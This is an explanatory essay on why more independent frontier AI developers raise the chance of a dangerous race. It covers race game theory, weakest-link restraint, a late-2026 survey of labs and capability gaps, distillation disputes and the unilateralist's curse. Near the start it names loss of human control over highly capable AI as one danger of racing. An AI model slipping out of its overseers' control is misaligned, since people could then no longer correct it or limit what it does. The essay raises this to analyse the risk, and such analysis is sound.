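# Many possible starters: how the number of independent actors raises the risk from transformative AI development

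## The problem and the basic ideas behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy, science and the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, some governments support such work, and each of these actors decides for itself whether to continue and how fast. The number of actors matters because development stays slow and careful only if every frontier developer (an actor able to train models at or near the most capable level that exists) keeps it that way, whereas one is enough to start a race. Suppose nine developers out of ten show restraint, meaning that they develop more slowly or more carefully than they would out of self-interest alone. The tenth can still start a race in which each speeds up for fear that another will arrive first, and the other nine cannot prevent this by showing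 even more restraint.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of an AI race between states. A country that races may lose. The race may lead to war, because rivals would hand more military decisions to machines and find it harder to judge who was ahead. And people may lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, because a developer in a hurry has less time to check whether its system does what people want. AI could also be misused, for instance by a group that uses it to design a new biological weapon. Nobody has measured how much racing adds to each danger, so the case rests on argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explicitly assume that racing raises these risks, reasoning that speed leaves less room for caution and less time for society to adapt.

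### Three channels from numbers to danger

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them starts a race. Suppose each developer has a one in ten chance in a given year of triggering a race, for example through a rushed launch or a government crash programme. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 19 percent with two developers, 41 percent with five and 65 percent with ten. Real developers watch and copy one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. The problem remains even if every developer means well, because when anyone can go ahead alone, the most optimistic developer decides the outcome, an effect philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

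Competition between several developers often also adds pressure to cut back on safety, because a rival may pull ahead during a month spent on testing. How much an added rival increases this pressure, and whether it always does, depends on details that researchers study with formal race models.

Having more developers also makes it harder to agree to slow down, because the agreement has to bind every frontier developer and somebody has to check that each one complies. The number of relationships to manage rises from one between two developers to forty-five among ten. A single capable actor that stays outside the agreement can spoil it for the rest, and the slowdowns proposed in 2026 also face this problem.

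A policy can weaken one of these channels without weakening another. For example, a law that puts every developer in one country under the same safety tests relieves the competitive pressure among them, but it doesn't reduce their number or cover developers abroad.

### Why a careful company may still hurry

Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake fault. Such a fault endangers pedestrians as well as the buyer. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders unless the law makes them pay for it, and the law may not be able to do that with AI. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company owns, so the company that caused it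 could lose only what it has, and others would bear the rest of the cost. An actor's hazard externality is the part of the danger from its speed that falls on everyone else.

The paper is an early statement of the concern in AI policy writing, and all three authors were at OpenAI when they wrote it. In their account, one company spends less on safety to move faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. This race to the bottom on safety can continue until winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner. Askell and her co-authors class it as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting serves it better.

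Competition alone does not produce this result. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and wary customers already make those firms bear much of the cost of their failures. Some competition, such as a price war, benefits nearly everyone except the sellers. The argument also assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, though Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers. They analyse the more pessimistic cases and do not make a forecast. Even so, some companies took the possibility seriously enough to make promises about it. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level general AI before it did, it would stop competing with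 that project and start assisting it, which would leave one fewer competitor.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) places this worry in a much wider catalogue, which sorts the ways many interacting AI systems can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It defines conflict broadly, as any case where parties with partly different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This includes races to the bottom. The paper is mainly about AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, and mostly leaves competition between firms and states to other writers, but two of its conclusions apply there too. The first is that private actors left to themselves will do too little about risks with this structure. The second is that AI systems that faithfully serve their owners do not solve the problem, because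 the owners' interests may still clash.

### Two games that look alike

Whether it makes sense for a developer to wait depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory studies such choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) with the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would gain by going to the other shop alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it is not necessarily the best outcome or the only equilibrium.

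The table below shows payoffs for two developers, A and B. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, since nobody knows the real values.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Promises to wait do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. A penalty of more than 1 for racing, applied to both, would make waiting the better choice in every case.

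The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The table above becomes a stag hunt if we change only the payoff for racing alone, from 4 to 2.

**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does best by racing if B races. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the developers reach depends on trust. Askell and her co-authors give a simple rule, in which each side weights its payoffs by the probability p that the other cooperates. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back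 is worth 3p and racing is worth 3p + 1, so racing is better however much A trusts B. Agreements are therefore easier to reach in a stag hunt, because a developer that trusts its rival can wait without acting against its own interest.

The usual case for racing to build AI assumes the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this case undermines itself. Its supporters want to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) first because they expect it to overpower any army. But a system that could do that would also threaten the state that built it if the state lost control of it. Winning alone is then worth much less than it looks, and the stag hunt describes the situation better. If AI instead spread gradually through the economy, as the machinery of the industrial revolution did, Katzke and Futerman expect rivals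 to keep rough military parity, which would also weaken the reason to race.

Roussel and colleagues reduce the disagreement to one quantity, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. They set the benefit at 1 and assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A state certain to win would then expect 0.85 from racing, minus 0.15 times the harm from catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.70 if catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and 0.10 if catastrophe is five times as bad. When the harm is low, a race is the only stable outcome in the model, a situation they call Preemption. When the harm is higher, the model can produce Trust, where a mutual pause is stable as long as each side believes the other is pausing. Near-equal rivals are the most likely to be in Preemption, because each has a real chance of getting ahead by cutting corners.

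The two games may also describe different decisions by the same companies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models handle strategic situations, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

All of this work assumes certain payoffs, but actors respond to the payoffs they believe in. Suppose that A fears losing control and believes it is in a stag hunt, while B thinks the fear is overblown and believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. Knowing this, A does best to race too, so its caution doesn't prevent the race. One developer as confident as B is enough to cause this, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be that confident. The model of Roussel and colleagues cannot show this effect because it has only two players, a choice they defend by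 pointing out that few states have the computing power and talent to compete.

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

A public good is something that benefits everybody once it exists, including those who did nothing to supply it. Safety from an AI catastrophe is such a good. Contributions to public goods do not always add up, however. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes the ordinary case, where the total counts, from two others. For a best-shot good only the largest contribution counts. For a weakest-link good only the smallest does:

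X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount that everyone enjoys and x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of the n parties. Suppose three developers have care levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. X is then 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 even if the most careful developer goes up to 1. Adding a fourth developer can lower X but not raise it.

The economist Scott Barrett gives real examples of best-shot and weakest-link goods in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Inventing a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because one country's success served all. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the virus survives if one country fails to eliminate it. His later book *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) has separate chapters on weakest links and on mutual restraint, meaning agreements about what states ought not to do. Calling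 restraint in AI a weakest-link good therefore combines the two ideas.

Hirshleifer showed that parties undersupply weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods, because a party that shirks also reduces its own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern among experimental subjects, with the least free riding in the weakest-link case. But the result doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the weakest-link formula describes how contributions combine and doesn't specify what each party wants. Barrett makes this point about disease eradication. If the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease once all others have done so, the countries only need to coordinate. If it would not gain even then, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, although eradication still depends on the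 weakest link. An AI developer may gain from breaking ranks in a way that no country ever gained from keeping smallpox.

Smallpox also shows that cooperation can be hard even when every country gains from it. Eradication cost about $100 million beyond ordinary control of the disease and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Rich and poor countries both gained, and Barrett judged that coordination should have been enough. The campaign still nearly failed, and it had barely enough money and some political luck. It also had a clear target of no cases anywhere, whereas nobody can say how much caution with AI is enough. Research on climate agreements suggests that this uncertainty matters. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports work by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which uncertainty about where the danger begins turned a coordination game back into a prisoner's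 dilemma, and people in their experiments mostly stopped cooperating.

The weakest link is the least careful actor among those able to do the dangerous thing, who may not be the least careful overall. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) remarks that Monaco and Montenegro could ignore every climate agreement without much effect, because they emit so little. Similarly, a reckless group with no access to advanced chips does not set the level of safety in frontier AI. That level depends heavily on which actors are able to do the dangerous thing and how quickly others can join them.

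## Who could start or join a dangerous race

As of late 2026, three companies can push the frontier of AI forward: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. About seven more can match the leaders' models within months. These are Meta, xAI and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Beyond these ten, anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models that some developers publish. In the earlier example, the yearly chance that at least one developer triggers a race is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. The number of relationships involved in an agreement also rises, from three to forty-five.

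### The count in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each led independent rankings of AI models. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many tests. In November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A few months earlier, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as the leading companies, so a count of the leaders can go out of date quickly.

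Meta and xAI are harder to classify. Both have spent billions of dollars on AI, and Second Thoughts judges both efforts unsuccessful. Yet Meta's Muse Spark was only about two months behind the leaders in April 2026, and xAI's Grok 4 had the top score in Epoch AI's table when it came out in July 2025. Amazon is on the list because of Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Ergo about six months behind the best models.

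Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best Chinese model on Raschka's measure. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has examined models from Z.ai and DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Alibaba's best model scored close to those of Moonshot and Z.ai on Epoch AI's index in the spring. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax also build large models, so the list of leading Chinese developers has no clear cutoff. The list has grown since early 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that three to five American companies and one Chinese company were at or near the frontier.

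All ten are companies, but a government can start a race without training a model itself, for instance by ordering a crash programme. The US and Chinese governments matter most because the ten companies are based in those countries. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that the White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". China's declared aims are different. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for human-level general AI. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that this is changing.

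Far more people only use released models. A developer makes a model "open-weight" by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that others can run it on their own machines. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public website and running the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads a model cannot use it to advance the state of the art, but can remove its safeguards and misuse it. The number of actors who matter therefore depends on the danger being considered. The ten companies matter most for the risk that a developer trains a system it cannot control, but the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from everyone who can run a capable enough model.

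### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap between leading developers and followers by taking a follower's model, finding the first leading model that scored at least as high, and counting the days between the two releases. For example, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the method to a single skill, hacking.

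| Who trails whom | Gap | Source and period |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US developers, one behind another | About two months | Calculated from Epoch AI's scores, April 2026 |
| Chinese models behind US models | Seven months on average, between four and fourteen | Epoch AI, since 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 behind US models | About eight months | CAISI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Four months on average | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 |
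| Best open-weight model behind closed ones | Three months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones on hacking | Six to seven months | Barry, November 2026 |

The estimated gap between American developers comes from two comparisons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in mid-April, scored slightly below a Google model from eight weeks before, and Meta's Muse Spark scored slightly below an Anthropic model from nine weeks before. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which spans more than ten points for each model. The leading American developers were within about four points of one another, too close for the tests to rank them reliably.

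All these gaps are measured between public releases, and companies may hold finished models back. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead.

Other widely reported figures make the gap look almost closed. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Percentages like these mean little when a test has become easy for every good model. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6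 percent on a set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

The choice of tests can also sharply change how models compare. In the summer, the best Chinese models scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The change came partly from new American models and partly from new tests in the index.

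Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, had a similarly mixed record. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had all but erased the American lead, citing a comparison of how well models build the visible part of websites. But scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), counted that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Measurements of the gap in months are more useful here than percentages, and they consistently show Chinese models behind by months rather than years. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations showed China behind throughout the past year, while commentators kept describing it as catching up.

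### What keeps others out

Computing power is the highest barrier. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, calls it the most important ingredient of frontier models. Epoch AI, which sells no models, also concludes that it is the biggest factor in who can compete. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, by Epoch AI's count.

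However, a developer can rent chips instead of owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer with enough money could therefore try to rent the rest. It would often have to rent from a competitor, since Google and Amazon build their own models.

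Second Thoughts puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars and says that only five companies have been able to spend that much. Epoch AI expects the leading developers soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each and hold millions of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that yearly capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The Stanford index puts private investment in AI, which excludes government spending, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. A small company can still get the money it needs from investors. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI notes that the stock market valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026.

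AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Chinese developers also pay about 60 percent more for computing power than they would without American export controls. It adds that Chinese companies reportedly spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones. Many have rented chips in other Asian countries, but the US government recently tightened its rules on this, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases as a result. Electricity seems to be less of an obstacle, since the Stanford index ranks China first in energy infrastructure.

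The leading companies also pay much more for skilled staff. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. But China has plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and a growing share stay to work, 80,000 Hours reports. Money and chips also don't make up for poor organisation. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI computing power, yet its results have been weak, which Second Thoughts blames on dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.

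### How capability spreads

Followers keep up partly because following takes less effort than leading. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader who blocks the wind.

The simplest way to obtain a capable model is to download one with open weights. This saves the user the whole cost of training, and another developer can use the weights as the starting point for its own model. Nobody can take the weights back once they are public. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use the model for hacking.

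A joint British and American test suggests how soon dangerous skills become available in this way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models, all closed, had done this before in the two institutes' tests. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies at most to small and poorly protected companies.

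Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model whose weights it cannot download. The developer sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation is a normal technique. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers its customers tools for it.

DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training several smaller models on the answers of its model R1. On a mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 percent, so distillation cannot fit all of a large model's abilities into a very small one. Epoch AI expects that followers who use distillation will still need large-scale training by trial and error for their models to reason well in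 many settings.

#### The dispute over distillation

The United States and China disagree about distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting abilities from its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published similar evidence. ChinaTalk describes a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, which came to light in September. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

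How much distillation helps is uncertain. The best estimate ChinaTalk found comes from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, or 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that others have measured.

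This estimate can be converted into computing power if each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to a lead, as past trends roughly suggest. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so half the lead corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four. Distillation would then be worth as much to a Chinese company as quadrupling its computing power. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of several, which is too little to cancel a tenfold disadvantage. But both estimates rely on the same experiments with R1, so their agreement provides less support than it would if they were independent.

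American companies now try to block distillation, mainly by hiding the reasoning their models produce before answering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough. Distillers can learn from the commands a model has to show when it works on a programmer's computer, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months if the defences work.

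#### Theft, better methods and people who leave

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the model without paying for its training. He would still need many chips to run it for large numbers of users, and he could not learn how to train the next model from the weights alone. ChinaTalk lists theft as one reason following the United States is worth more to China than the 6.5 months from distillation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants strict security standards for model weights and government help against the most capable attackers.

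More efficient algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it has. Followers invent some of these algorithms themselves but copy many from others. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had reasoning models within months. Just knowing that something is possible seems to help. Epoch AI doubts that copying does much to close the gap, because the leaders copy too, and they keep advancing during the three months a follower's new training run may take.

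Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, which has much less computing power, though many others move to the companies with the most. A group that leaves can also start a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Anthropic now leads the field, so such a departure can add a frontier developer within a few years. Thinking Machines Lab has so far released cheaper models that do not compete with the leading ones.

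### Why the number changes over time

Reaching any fixed level of capability takes less computation over time, while leading takes more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and its March 2023 version scored 126 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as many calculations and scored 146 points in December 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's table, that of Grok 4, took roughly 24 times as many as GPT-4. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and none of these numbers include the experiments that come before a final training run. DeepSeek may also have saved computation through distillation. Even so, both trends are far too large for such errors to explain.

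Suppose, as an invented example, that today's best model costs $4 billion to train and that the cost of matching it falls by 75% each year. Matching it then costs $1 billion after one year and $250 million after two. If 3 developers can spend at least $4 billion, 10 can spend at least $1 billion, and 40 can spend at least $250 million, the number able to build such a model grows from 3 to 10 to 40. If the cost of training the best model doubles each year, it reaches $16 billion after the same two years, and perhaps only two of the original three developers can still afford to train it.

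Whether the number of dangerous actors grows or shrinks depends on how capable a system must be to be dangerous. If the threshold is fixed, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network unaided, more developers reach it every year. If only the most advanced system of its day is dangerous, perhaps because it could design its own successor, rising costs may keep the number of such actors small.

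### Do only a handful of actors matter?

There is a good case that only the leaders matter. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. Roussel and colleagues limited their model to two players because so few states can compete. If two or three companies decide how fast the frontier moves, the risk from having many actors is much smaller than a list of ten developers suggests.

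Developers behind the leaders may soon pose the same risks. 80,000 Hours expects whatever is worrying about the most powerful American AI to be true of Chinese AI about six months later. A follower can also start a race. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that it said had cost $6 million to train. The model was not the best in the world, but Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

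However, followers depend partly on the leaders. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. If the leaders slowed down, their followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though they would not stop.

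The right number thus depends on how long restraint has to last. For a delay of a few weeks, only the three leaders matter, since nobody else is likely to overtake them in that time. Over half a year or more, most of the ten could reach the level at which the leaders stopped, so a count of three is too low. Amodei, who runs one of the three, seems to accept both points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". According to a paraphrase by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But in an earlier essay, quoted by Qian, he warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

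## Why the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

The earlier figures for the chance that at least one developer triggers a race come from a simple formula. If each of n actors independently starts one with probability p in a given year, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one starts a race is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one starts, if each has a 5% chance | Chance each can have if the total is to stay at 5% |
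|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.51% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |

Twenty actors would each have to be about twenty times as careful as a single actor to keep the overall risk the same. This would be hard to check, because a developer with a 5 percent chance of starting a race each year goes about twenty years on average before it starts one. A few years without a race are therefore little evidence that a developer is careful enough.

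The risk grows with time as well as with the number of actors. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models how long a civilisation survives when E people or groups could each end it and each has a yearly probability P of doing so. The chance that it lasts y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), so doubling the number of actors raises the risk as much as doubling the number of years. The risk reaches 50 percent after roughly 0.7/(E × P) years. If P is 1 percent, that takes about 23 years with three actors and 7 years with ten. Sotos was writing about engineered diseases and assumed that the first use of one would end the civilisation. An AI race could still end well, so for AI the formula gives the chance that a race starts, which is higher than the chance of a catastrophe.

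### Unequal and connected actors

Real actors differ in how likely they are to start a race. If their probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one starts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With five actors at 5 percent each, that chance is 23 percent. If one of them is at 21 percent and the other four are at 1 percent, the average is still 5 percent but the chance rises to 24 percent. Sotos points out that, for any given average, the chance is lowest when the probabilities are equal.

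Because of this imbalance, extra caution helps most when it comes from the most reckless actor. In the unequal example, if the four careful actors all halve their risk, the total risk falls only from 24 to 23 percent. If the reckless actor alone halves its risk, the total falls to 14 percent.

Shared causes, by contrast, make the number of actors matter less. Suppose that one year in ten brings an international crisis, that each actor has a 50 percent chance of starting a race in such a year, and that nobody starts one in a calm year. Each actor's average chance is still 5 percent a year. But the chance that at least one starts a race is now just under 10 percent with five actors and 10 percent with twenty, instead of the 23 and 64 percent it would be if they acted independently. The risk can't exceed the chance of a crisis, so adding actors after the first few hardly raises it.

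If the actors always make the same choice, for instance because one government directs them all, the total stays at 5 percent however many there are, so they count as one actor. The ten companies described earlier amount to fewer than ten independent starters because they react to the same news and some answer to the same government. By the same reasoning, a new developer in a country that had none probably adds more risk than another in California.

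### The unilateralist's curse

The formula leaves open why a responsible actor would ever start something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that honest mistakes are enough. In their model, N actors each consider whether to carry out a project, and any one of them can do it alone. The project's true value to the world is V*, which nobody knows. Each actor forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, the project is harmful, and a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability

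p = 1 − F(−V*)

Here F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of the N actors goes ahead is 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ, which is the earlier formula with this value of p.

Suppose a project has V* = −1 and actors' errors in judging it follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 1. An actor goes ahead only if it overestimates the project's value by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with twenty.

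The risk depends on how bad the project is compared with the size of the errors. At V* = −2, the chance that at least one of five actors starts the project is only 11 percent, because few people misjudge something so clearly harmful. If the typical error doubles as well, the chance goes back up to 58 percent. The curse is therefore worst where informed people disagree widely, as they do about AI. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Some of this disagreement must be error, since the researchers cannot all be right.

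By contrast, a good project with V* = +1 is dropped only if all five actors badly underestimate it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

Good intentions do not solve the problem, because the model already assumes that every actor wants what is best for the world. The actors are not optimistic as a group either, since their errors average out to zero. But the actor with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is usually too high. With five actors it is 1.16 above the true value on average, and with twenty it is 1.87 above. The average of all the estimates gets closer to the true value as the group grows. Bostrom and his co-authors connect this with a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which shows that large juries tend to reach the right verdict when the majority decides. They lose that reliability if any juror can decide alone.

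One historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who started Britain's atomic bomb project, may be another example. Such decisions are especially dangerous when nobody can undo them.

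### How much more cautious should each actor be?

An actor can partly correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if all the others hold back, in which case their estimates were probably lower than its own. The actor should therefore judge how good the project is likely to be on the assumption that everyone else is less optimistic. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than the item seems to be worth.

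Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an actor's estimate should be before it goes ahead. They assume that V* follows the standard normal distribution, so good and bad projects are equally common. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. For four actors and a project with V* = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken start from 50 percent to 9 percent. A project with V* = +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

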